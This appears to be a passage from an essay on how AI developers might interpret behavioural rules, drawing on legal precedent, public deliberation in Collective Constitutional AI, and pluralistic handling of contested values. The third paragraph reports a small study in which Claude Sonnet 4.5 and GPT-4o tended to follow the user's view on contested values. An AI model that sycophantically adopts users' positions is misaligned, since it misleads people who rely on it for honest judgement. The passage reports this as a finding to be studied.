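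Precedents don't solve Kripke's puzzle, because written reasons also need interpreting. Caputo accepts that several rules can fit the precedents equally well, so judges choose between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Courts can manage this because other courts review their decisions, and a developer who borrowed precedents without any system of appeal would leave out the more useful part. Caputo and colleagues find nothing comparable to this review in current training. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop slowly, one case at a time, whereas a deployed model can repeat an interpretation across millions of conversations at once.

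Discussion could make raters' judgements more alike before anyone writes a rule. It may have done so for OpenAI's researchers, who rarely disagreed about pairs of summaries they had discussed. Larger projects have mostly asked people to vote. For Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. He et al. criticise some of the resulting principles as vague, such as choosing the "most worthwhile" response. They also note that legislators can agree more easily on vague wording, because each can have a different meaning in mind. The same is probably true of the public, so a group would learn more about whether it really agreed by discussing particular cases, such as the letters.

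When people still disagree, a model could say so. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want models to admit the limits of any view they express, point out when values conflict, and change position only for good reasons. A model asked for the letters might explain that some carers would see them as a kindness and others as a betrayal, and ask what the mother would have wanted. The model would have a reason to change its position if the daughter replied that her mother had asked for such letters before she became ill, but not if she only repeated the request more angrily. In a small test on prompts about contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on how they revised their own views.

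Developers can't find out whether a model does this by showing it pairs of ready-made answers. Razeghi notes that such pairs don't show how often a model writing its own reply would ask a question, refuse or go ahead. Raters would have to read whole conversations and decide whether each change of position had a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about that too, so raters would need written guidelines.
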